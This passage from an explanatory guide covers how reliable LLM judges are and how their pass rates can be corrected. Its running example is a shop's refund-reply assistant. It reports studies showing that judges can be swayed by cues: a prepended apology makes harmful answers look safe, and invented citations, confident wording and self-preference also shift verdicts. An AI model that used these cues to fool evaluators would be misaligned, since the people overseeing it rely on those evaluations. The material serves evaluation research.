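The staff should remove model names from the judge's prompt, along with phrases such as "your previous answer". The judge should also grade replies in a new conversation, not in the one where the same model wrote them. These steps leave each model's writing style unchanged, and Ansari and colleagues measured the bias of 1.22 places with the names hidden. A third model could rewrite all the replies in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. This is risky for refund replies, because a rewrite that drops "from delivery" changes the correct verdict.

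Where possible, the judge should come from a model family that supplied none of the candidate answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for evaluation, but warns that some of the bias may remain if the models' training data overlaps.

To measure the bias, the staff need several judges and several candidates. Suppose they try three versions of the assistant, one built on a model from each of families A, B and C, and have a judge from each family grade 200 replies from every version. The table shows the share of replies that each judge passed.

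| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Judge B | 84% | 78% | 72% |
| Judge C | 90% | 84% | 86% |

Judge A passes more replies from its own assistant, assistant A, than from the others. Judge B also passes assistant A's replies most often, so assistant A is probably better. Judge A's pass rate is 2 points higher than judge B's for every assistant, including judge B's own, so neither judge shows self-preference.

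On replies from assistants A and B, judge C's pass rate is 5 percentage points above the average of the other two judges, which is general leniency. On replies from its own assistant, the gap is 13 points. The extra 8 points, or about 16 of the 200 replies, may be self-preference. The staff should have all three judges grade the same replies, since using different samples would add random variation to the gaps.

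The table can't show whether judge C is wrong about those replies. Assistant C might phrase the deadline in an unusual but correct way that only judge C accepts. The staff should label the replies on which the judges disagree, without seeing which assistant wrote them or what the judges decided. They should also label a random sample of the rest, because all three judges may make the same mistake. Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five families tended to mark the same failed criteria as met, even on tasks where every model had failed.

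With these labels, the staff can calculate the same ratio as Pombal and colleagues. If judge C wrongly passed 12 of 20 bad replies from assistant C and 15 of 50 from the other two, its false-pass rates would be 60% and 30%, and the ratio would be 2. The staff should weight the labelled replies to reflect how common disputed and undisputed replies are, since disputed ones would otherwise count too heavily.

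Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to authorship, such as a preference for longer replies. In pairwise comparisons, answer order can have a larger effect than model family. Awuni and colleagues found that 55% of verdicts reversed when they swapped the order of the answers. The staff should therefore test for length and order effects before they attribute a gap to self-preference.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they applied their control, including increases for some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Combining judges from several model families, which a later section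 covers, helps more.

A judge from another family may not be independent either. Developers seldom publish their full training data, so the staff can't know whether judge B learned from text that model A generated. If it did, both judges could favour assistant A, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. The staff's own labels would still show that both judges were passing too many of assistant A's bad replies.

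## Testing for leniency and for the influence of tone, authority and other cues

A judge can also be lenient, meaning that it tends to err towards a pass, whichever model wrote the reply. In the earlier table of 100 replies, the shop's judge passed 12 of the 20 bad ones and failed only 4 of the 80 good ones.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues estimated it separately from ordinary error in a 2024 paper whose title is also *Judging the Judges*. In their model, a judge reaches the right verdict with probability *P*c. In all other cases it guesses, and *P*₊ is the probability that the guess is a pass. A *P*₊ above 0.5 indicates leniency. Under this model, a table of verdicts gives both values:

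*P*c = share of good replies passed + share of bad replies failed − 1

*P*₊ = share of bad replies passed / (1 − *P*c)

For the shop, *P*c is 0.95 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.35, and *P*₊ is 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92. The judge is therefore very lenient in the 65% of cases where it doesn't recognise the right verdict.

Thakur and colleagues had models from 2023 and 2024 mark answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. The leniency estimate, *P*₊, was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. Of the eight judges with published estimates, only JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, was below 0.5. But in a direct count of errors, the judges closest to the human markers tended to make more false fails than false passes, so the evidence of leniency is stronger for the weaker judges.

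Even the better judges often accepted incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that left out part of the required information. At the shop, the answer "You have 30 days" would be incomplete in this way because it doesn't say when the 30 days start.

### Strict judges and clustered scores

Newer judges are often too strict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge set-ups with those of workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. A score of 7 out of 9 meant that a response was usable without edits. Of the 33 set-ups, 29 gave lower scores on average than the workers did.

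| Rater | Average difference from workers | Share scored 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.91 | 97.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B gave almost the same average score as the workers but accepted 17 percentage points more responses, because its scores clustered near the pass mark. Llama gave nearly every response the same score. Only one worker rated each response, so the study can't show whether the worker or the model was right about a particular response. But random disagreement among workers wouldn't explain an average gap of more than three points.

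Judges were lenient on other tasks. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges assessing feedback on 366 incorrect student programs recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges were more lenient than human experts and the fifth, GPT-5.4, was slightly stricter. Leniency therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so GPT-4o's generous marks in the Polish law exam don't show how it would grade refund replies.

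Score clustering also varies between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS judges used most of a 10-point scale for mathematical solutions, while two Qwen3 judges mostly gave scores near 10. Changing the GPT-OSS judges' prompt shifted their scores but hardly changed the ranking. In an essay test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each one-point rise in the human score. The scores of a judge as noisy as one human rater would have risen by more than 0.50 points.

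A judge can also exaggerate differences in quality. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of programs. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the quality gap was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the rater's.

Clustered scores can make the pass rate badly wrong without changing the ranking. Suppose the staff and the judge score 100 refund replies for clarity from 1 to 10, and a reply needs at least 7 to pass.

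| Staff score | Judge score | Replies | Staff verdict | Judge verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | Fail | Pass |
| 6 | 8 | 25 | Fail | Pass |
| 8 | 9 | 30 | Pass | Pass |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | Pass | Pass |

Every correlation in this example is 1, but the staff pass 50 replies and the judge passes 90. The judge's scores are 1.65 points higher on average and spread over half the range. The staff can find this problem by plotting both sets of scores side by side, comparing their averages and standard deviations, and tabulating passes and fails at the pass mark they intend to use. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) adds that a provider can change a model without notice, so the staff should repeat the comparison regularly.

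### Changing one feature at a time

A confusion table can show that the judge passes bad replies, but not which features of those replies made it pass them. To find out, the staff need to add or change one feature that shouldn't matter, keep the rest of the reply the same, and count how many verdicts change.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test six judges for 12 biases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each of several hundred maths and science questions. Other pairs came from collections of preferred and rejected answers. The edits included rewriting an answer in an emotional tone, adding an invented citation, and telling the judge that, for example, 90% of people preferred one answer.

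After subtracting the ordinary variation between runs, the effect of an edit is

effect = consistency rate − robustness rate

where the consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same in a repeated run, and the robustness rate is the share that stay the same after the edit. For example, GPT-4o kept 99.8% of its verdicts on the maths and science pairs in a repeated run and 69.9% after an emotional rewrite, a difference of about 30 points. The table gives the same calculation for all six judges, in percentage points.

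| Judge | Emotional wording | Claimed majority | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 13 | 14 |
| GLM-4 | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 34 | 31 | 5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 34 | 19 | 13 |

The judges were generally less likely to choose emotional answers. Accuracy usually fell when the better answer was emotional and rose when the worse one was. Fearful wording had the largest effect and cheerful wording the smallest. Among citations, a web address changed fewer verdicts than a book reference or a quotation.

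Whether a bias looks harmful depends on which answer is edited. If a judge distrusts citations, adding one to the worse answer makes the judge look more accurate, even though it is reacting to the citation. For this reason, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of the tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, adding citations and padding to either answer. They tested seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text.

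The median decision model was right on 66% of the pairs in the citation test. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised its accuracy to 81%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

The tests also need a control for the effect of adding any text at all. Lukassen and colleagues found that a note saying an answer's author belonged to a particular group, such as refugees, changed no more of the decision models' verdicts than a note about a "software engineer". Without that control, the small changes could have looked like prejudice against the groups.

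### Apologies and safety verdicts

Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology may make an answer look safe to a judge even if the answer goes on to comply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024. They put a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" at the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content.

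In one test, the judge compared each answer with an edited copy of it and should have called a tie. The other test used answers from two different models and measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its answers began with the apology. Positive figures mean the judge favoured the apology.

| Judge | Answer against its own copy: net preference | Two models: change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
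| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 points | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 points | +10 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

The effect is much larger in the first test because the two answers differ in nothing else. The second test is closer to ordinary use, and a shift of 15 points could still reverse a comparison between two models. A friendly closing offer of further help barely changed the results of the second test. Fake sources either made no difference or lowered the win rate by up to 8 points.

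A judge's agreement with human annotators didn't predict how much these edits would affect it. Larger models generally agreed with the annotators more often than smaller ones, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were among the judges most affected by the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether an answer contains a particular kind of harm instead of which answer is safer.

### Planted errors

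A judge that ignored every edit would get a perfect score on all these tests. The reverse test therefore makes an answer worse and checks whether the verdict changes. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests, includes both kinds of edit for this reason.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, made 2,400 edited answers. Most contained a planted error, such as a wrong number or a missing fact, and 516 had harmless changes. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo missed the errors when it scored one answer at a time. A miss means that the score didn't fall or, when GPT-4 Turbo had a reference answer, that the faulty answer got full marks.

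| Prompt | Writing errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless edits not penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| With a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| With a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

The rubric made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to both errors and harmless changes. One likely reason is the rubric's three-point scale, which leaves little room to deduct for a small mistake. A five-point scale helped slightly. Sometimes the judge's explanation mentioned the error but the score stayed the same.

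With a reference answer, Llama 3 70B missed only 1% to 5% of the errors, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits, so it was marking down nearly everything. A single measure can also mislead with yes/no verdicts. In the paired-answer test by Bagaria and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B passed both answers in 21.7% of pairs and failed both in 22.7%. These errors nearly cancel in the overall pass rate, so the judge would look neither lenient nor strict.

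LLMBar tests whether an attractive style can hide a failure to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs of answers, one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In 319 of the pairs, the worse answer often has a more engaging tone or better formatting. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time.

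GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the deceptive ones. Its accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose to 80.8% when the prompt told it to check first whether an answer carried out the instruction and added a few similar rules, and to 82.8% when it also wrote its own criteria and reference answer. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the deceptive pairs, partly because Zeng and colleagues had kept only pairs that misled most of their ChatGPT-based judges.

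Newer judges can do better on LLMBar but still make mistakes, as Soumik's test of Claude Sonnet 4 showed. They can also catch planted errors very reliably when the criteria cover those errors, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did with the flawed security reports.

### How far the older results apply to reasoning models

Some of these biases have weakened. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted an effect as a bias only if it clearly exceeded 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, neither claims about majority opinion nor the name of a famous model still biased any of the five. The newer models reacted to emotional wording and invented citations at least as strongly as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o did on the same prompts.

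The result for emotional wording may overstate the bias. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewriting sometimes made the answer worse. In one example from Ye and colleagues, a sentence about which of two numbers is larger includes the claim that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A judge assessing clarity could reasonably mark that down. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would show whether their quality fell, but neither study collected them.

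Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without a thinking mode and found that thinking made verdicts more stable for every bias it tested, including majority claims. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a new weakness in reasoning models, whose verdicts were influenced by phrases such as "wait, let me think". Special instructions in the prompt reduced the biases in that study by up to 19% but didn't eliminate them.

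The evidence is mixed on whether more accurate judges are harder to mislead. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that, among eight judges on LLMBar, the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places (correlation −0.957). *MAWILE* (2026), which covers more kinds of edit, found that more accurate judges were often better at noticing real damage but not necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant changes. A team that upgrades its judge should therefore run both tests again.

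### When a cue is fair evidence

One objection to controlled edits is that some of these cues are informative in ordinary use. People who give sources have often checked their facts, and a chatbot that apologises has usually refused the request. A judge that can't look anything up may be right to give these cues some weight.

The objection is weakest for the apology test, because the judge can read the harmful text that follows. Unexpectedly, most of the judges that reacted to fake sources in the safety study marked down the answers that cited them, and so did the decision models. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this may be sound judgement, since the citations were invented and some were implausible. A test with real citations would show whether judges distrust false sources or citations in general.

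A cue that is usually informative can mislead when the shop compares two assistants. Suppose the old version usually sounds confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. A judge that relies on tone will agree with the staff on those replies. If the new version always sounds confident, the same judge will pass more of its mistakes, and the agreement rate measured on the old version won't reveal the problem. A cue's relevance also depends on the criterion, since a sympathetic apology may deserve credit for tone but has no bearing on whether the reply gives the right deadline.

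### Both tests at the shop

The staff start with 100 correct replies that the judge passes and 100 wrong ones that it fails. Because real mistakes are rare, they create most of the wrong replies by editing correct ones. They then add one sentence at a time to every reply. For confident tone, they can borrow the design of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which adds phrases such as "I am confident that" to otherwise unchanged answers. The results might look like this:

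| Added sentence | Correct replies now failed | Wrong replies now passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 2 | 2 |
| "I am completely certain about this." | 1 | 15 |
| Citation of an invented consumer-law handbook | 12 | 2 |
| "Most customers agree with this answer." | 2 | 3 |
| "I'm so sorry for the trouble." | 3 | 2 |

This judge passes more wrong replies when they sound certain, and it fails some correct ones because of the citation. The staff would have missed the first problem if they had edited only correct replies, and the second if they had edited only wrong ones.

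For the reverse test, the staff plant errors in the 100 correct replies. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this automatically by changing numbers, deleting names or cutting off the end of a text. The staff could change 30 days to 60, replace "from delivery" with "from the day you ordered", or add "but don't worry too much about the date". If the judge catches 98 of the first kind, 81 of the second and 34 of the third, it needs a clearer rule about sentences that weaken or contradict the deadline.

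A high catch rate for planted errors doesn't guarantee a high rate for real ones. The shop's judge could catch 98% of the changed numbers and still miss most bad replies if the assistant rarely gets the number wrong but often leaves out the starting point. The staff should therefore plant the kinds of mistake they found while labelling, in about the same proportions.

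## Correcting scores with human labels and combining judges

The shop can use a judge that makes mistakes to get a good estimate of how many replies are right, as long as the staff know how often it makes each kind of mistake. The judge grades thousands of replies, and the staff also grade a small sample of them to find its error rates.

### Correcting a pass rate

The calculation needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad replies it fails. In the shop's table of 100 labelled replies, these were 95% and 40%. The replies that the judge passes are a mixture of good ones it passed correctly and bad ones it missed:

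observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language-model judges and added a confidence interval.

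Suppose the shop's judge passes 90% of 5,000 new replies. The corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. The table shows how much the corrected rate depends on the two error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 0.92 | 0.40 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 79% |

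With only 20 bad replies in the labelled set, the staff can't tell a specificity of 0.30 from one of 0.50, and more judge verdicts won't help. Small errors in the sensitivity matter even more, because most replies are good. The interval by Lee and colleagues accounts for both and runs from 73% to 100%.

The staff would learn more by labelling 100 random new replies and ignoring the judge. If 86 were good, the interval would run from about 78% to 91%. The judge does badly here because the formula divides by 0.35, which nearly triples every error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least about 85% accurate, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini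 was good enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

They also calculate that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points for a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of answers. This case is unusually easy because the corrected pass rate is zero. In their Chatbot Arena test with GPT-4.1-mini, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

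The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled replies and the new ones. The proportion of bad replies can differ between the two sets, so the staff can add suspected bad replies to the labelled set, as long as these are typical of bad replies. If most of them promise 60 days, an error the judge catches easily, the estimated specificity will be too high.

### Prediction-powered inference

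Another method corrects the average gap between judge and staff without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the replies and have the staff label it.
2. Have the judge grade all the replies, including the sample.
3. On the sample, calculate how far the judge's average is above the staff's.
4. Subtract that gap from the judge's average on the other replies.

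As a formula,

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *ŷᵢ* − (1/*m*) Σ (*ŷⱼ* − *yⱼ*)

where *ŷ* is the judge's verdict, *y* is the staff's, *n* is the number of replies that only the judge graded and *m* is the number that both graded. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 5.

If the shop drew its 100 labelled replies at random from the same week as the 5,000, it can subtract the gap between the judge's and the staff's pass rates on the sample from the judge's pass rate on the 5,000. The judge passed 88% of the sample and the staff passed 80%, so the estimate is 90% minus 8 points, or 82%, with an interval from 74% to 90%. The error-rate formula gave 86% because it magnifies the two-point rise in the judge's pass rate, from 88% on the sample to 90% on the 5,000, to almost six points. Each estimate is well within the other's interval.

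A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight if its verdicts say little about the staff's. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

estimate = staff average on the sample + λ × (judge average on the other replies − judge average on the sample)

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. The best value for the shop is about 0.52, which gives an estimate of 81% with an interval from 74% to 88%. The staff's labels alone give 80%, with an interval from 72% to 88%. The 5,000 judge verdicts add about as much information as 22 more human labels would.

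Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a rule of thumb for whether this is worth doing. The squared correlation between judge and human scores should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The shop's judge is at 0.19, despite an agreement rate of 84%.

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction, and that for yes/no verdicts no method using the same data is more precise than the tuned version. But their proof assumes that the labelled replies are a random sample of the ones under study. Suppose the staff reuse the old sample, in which 20% of replies were bad, for a new week in which only 5% are. The judge passes about 93% of the new replies. PPI subtracts 8 points and gives 85%. The true rate is 95%, which the error-rate formula recovers exactly if the judge's error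 rates haven't changed. A team that labels fresh random replies each time should use PPI, but one that has to reuse old labels may be better off with the error-rate formula.

### Comparing two versions

Comparisons are riskier than single estimates because the judge may make different mistakes on each version. Suppose versions A and B of the assistant both state the deadline correctly in 86% of replies, but B's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge catches 40% of A's mistakes and only 20% of B's. It then passes 90.1% of A's replies and 92.9% of B's. With 5,000 replies from each version, that gap is five standard errors, so B would look significantly better in an ordinary test. Correcting both scores with A's error rates widens the gap, because A then appears to be right 86% of the time and B 94%.

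Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was "almost perfect". This is probably because such scores contain little random variation, so even a small bias towards one version can produce a significant result. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding, despite a held-out validation set and two human raters. Arawjo's evalstats software applies prediction-powered inference (PPI) to nine common tests. It reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels, and even 15 is a bare minimum.

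*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reused error rates can fail badly. Two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often. The table shows the gap estimated from the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
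| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ clearly identified the better model, and even its interval missed the true value. On Gemma's answers, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, barely above the 1 expected from random guessing. On Qwen's answers, the sum was 1.38.

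Fiedler recommends checking this sum, minus 1, for each model before trusting any correction. For the shop's judge it is 0.35. If the value clearly differs between two models, they can't share error rates, and sharing may still be unsafe when it doesn't. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and their values didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. The shop therefore needs separate labels for each version.

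### Mapping judge scores onto the human scale

For scores on a scale, the staff can correct each score, not only the average. The simplest way is to match percentiles. In the earlier example of clustered clarity scores, the judge gave 25 of 100 replies a 7 or less, and the staff gave 25 a 4 or less, so a judge's 7 becomes a 4. Because that judge ranked the replies perfectly, this would correct every verdict. Mapping a judge's scores can't correct a wrong ranking.

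*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RULERS, which uses human scores to correct the judge's in its last step. A model first turns the human rubric into a fixed checklist for every text. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence that a program can check against the text. Finally, a regression fitted to human-scored texts combines the results into one number, and percentile matching puts that number on the human scale.

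Hong and colleagues applied the same mapping to ordinary scores from GPT-4o-mini to see how much the last step contributed. The mapping used 200 labelled texts, and the table gives weighted kappa with human scores.

| Material | Plain scores | Plain scores, mapped | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
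| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Mapping helped everywhere, but on both sets of essays the checklist and evidence added more. Part of that extra gain may come from the human labels, because the regression in RULERS could combine several scores and the plain judge supplied only one. With 100 labels instead of 200, RULERS lost 0.03 or less on three of the collections, but on summaries it fell to 0.34, below the plain scores after mapping. The four judges in the study all date from 2024, and the two Llama models did better on summaries with a simpler checklist method.

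For the shop, 100 to 200 labelled replies would be a sensible start, and the staff would have to test the mapping on replies they hadn't used to fit it.

### Panels of judges

Instead of correcting one judge, the shop could combine several. If each judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*, the error of the average of *k* judges has a standard deviation of

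σ · √[(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*]

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, averaging five judges reduces the standard deviation to 4.5 points. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces it only to 7.7 points, and no number of judges would bring it below 7.1. If every judge also scores 5 points too high, averaging doesn't remove that bias.

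Majority votes also handle mistakes poorly when each judge makes them more than half the time. Suppose the shop had three judges that erred independently, each with the error rates of its current judge.

| Rule | Good replies passed | Bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 35% |
| Fail if any of the three fails it | 86% | 78% |

A majority vote misses more bad replies than a single judge does. If staff check the failed replies, the shop would be better served by failing any reply that at least one judge rejects. Real judges share many of their mistakes, as Pombal and colleagues found across five model families, so both rules would probably change the results less than the table suggests.

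A panel of small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge, according to a study cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). Few researchers use panels, at least outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers and lists only one that combined the verdicts of several judges.

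*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove errors that judges share, without using human labels. The method uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from hidden influences on many of them, such as answer quality or a common preference for long answers. It then assumes the strongest shared influence is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that influence. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges.

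That figure is the best case, and the method assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If replies differ a lot in length but little in accuracy, and every judge scores long replies higher, CARE could treat length as quality. When this error seems possible, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify which influence reflects quality.

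### Choosing replies for human review

If the staff can check only some of the judge's verdicts, they should look where it is most likely to be wrong. Disagreement within a panel is an obvious sign, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges make. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine three signs of risk for each item, none of which needs human labels:

- how evenly the panel's combined preference is split between the two answers
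- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its verdict departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict
- how much the verdicts change when the answers swap places or the rubric has different wording

They convert each sign to a percentile *z* between 0 and 1 and calculate

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

so one extreme sign is enough to produce a high risk. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge chose the same answer and people preferred the other. The verdicts were unusually sensitive to answer order, so the item got a risk of 0.967 despite the unanimous vote.

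The table shows how often the majority vote was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half with the lowest risk, measured by either the split in votes or the new score.

| Benchmark | Judges | All items | Safest half by votes | Safest half by risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 25% | 20% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23% | 10% | 6% |
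| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 31% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 20% | 16% |

The first column of percentages also shows that panels can make many errors. Five judges voting together were wrong on 37% of LLMBar pairs, while the single judges in Soumik's test were wrong on 17% to 34% of a different sample. Some of the Chatbot Arena errors may reflect ordinary disagreement between human raters.

The risk score did better than counting votes on all five benchmarks, but averaging the judges' probabilities was nearly as good on some. On HaluEval, for example, averaging had an error rate of 8.1%, and the risk score had 7.9%. The two smallest test sets had only 83 and 40 items. HaluEval and MMLU had no swapped or reworded judgements, so their results don't test the third sign. Even among the safest items, between 6% and 24% of verdicts were wrong, so the shop can't treat a low risk score as proof that a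 verdict is right.

If staff label half of the risky replies and a tenth of the rest, any overall estimate should count each risky label twice and each of the others ten times. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes the GLIDE software library, lists an extension of PPI for samples selected according to the judge's uncertainty.

### Spending a judging budget where scores vary

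When a judge's scores change from run to run, averaging repeated runs makes them steadier, but some replies need more runs than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, always give the next run to the item with the largest

variance of its scores / number of runs so far

In the long run, an item whose scores have nine times the variance of another item's gets nine times as many runs. The variances are unknown at first, so the method starts by running every item equally often to estimate them.

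Two small models scored 1,000 answers on four qualities. When GPT-4.1-nano rated helpfulness with 50,000 runs in total, the largest error for any answer was 0.41 points when dividing the runs equally among the answers and 0.27 with the adaptive method. With equal division, the largest error was still 0.29 after 100,000 runs. The adaptive method needed about half as many runs for similar accuracy with both models and on all four qualities, but a poorly chosen setting eliminated this advantage.

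Those budgets allow 50 to 100 runs per answer, and the equal phase alone took about 20. A team that runs its judge three times per reply has no spare runs to reallocate. The errors are measured from the judge's own long-run average, so the method reduces noise but not bias. If the team only wants an overall pass rate and has plenty of replies, it is better to spend the money on judging more replies once each than on judging the same ones repeatedly.

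### What the staff can learn without labels

A team without human labels can still rule out a bad judge. It can run the judge repeatedly, swap the order of the answers and change the criteria to see whether the verdicts are stable and follow the prompt. DeShong and colleagues arrange several such checks into a sequence for choosing a judge to evaluate an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They look for missing, constant or off-scale scores, compare local judges with commercial ones, test for family bias, and check whether the choice between two coaching models depends on the judge.

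The checks found that one coaching model had produced cut-off answers and that one commercial judge had flagged facts as invented when no other judge did. On six of seven measures, two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, were about as similar to the commercial judges as the commercial judges were to each other. But no dental expert had graded the answers, and DeShong and colleagues state that only independent expert grading can show whether a judge's scores are accurate.

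In the shop's case, a 90% pass rate could come from a perfect judge and 90% good replies, or from the current judge and 86% good replies. Without human labels, we can't tell which from the verdicts. Planted errors narrow the possibilities but aren't enough to determine how many replies are good.

### What to report

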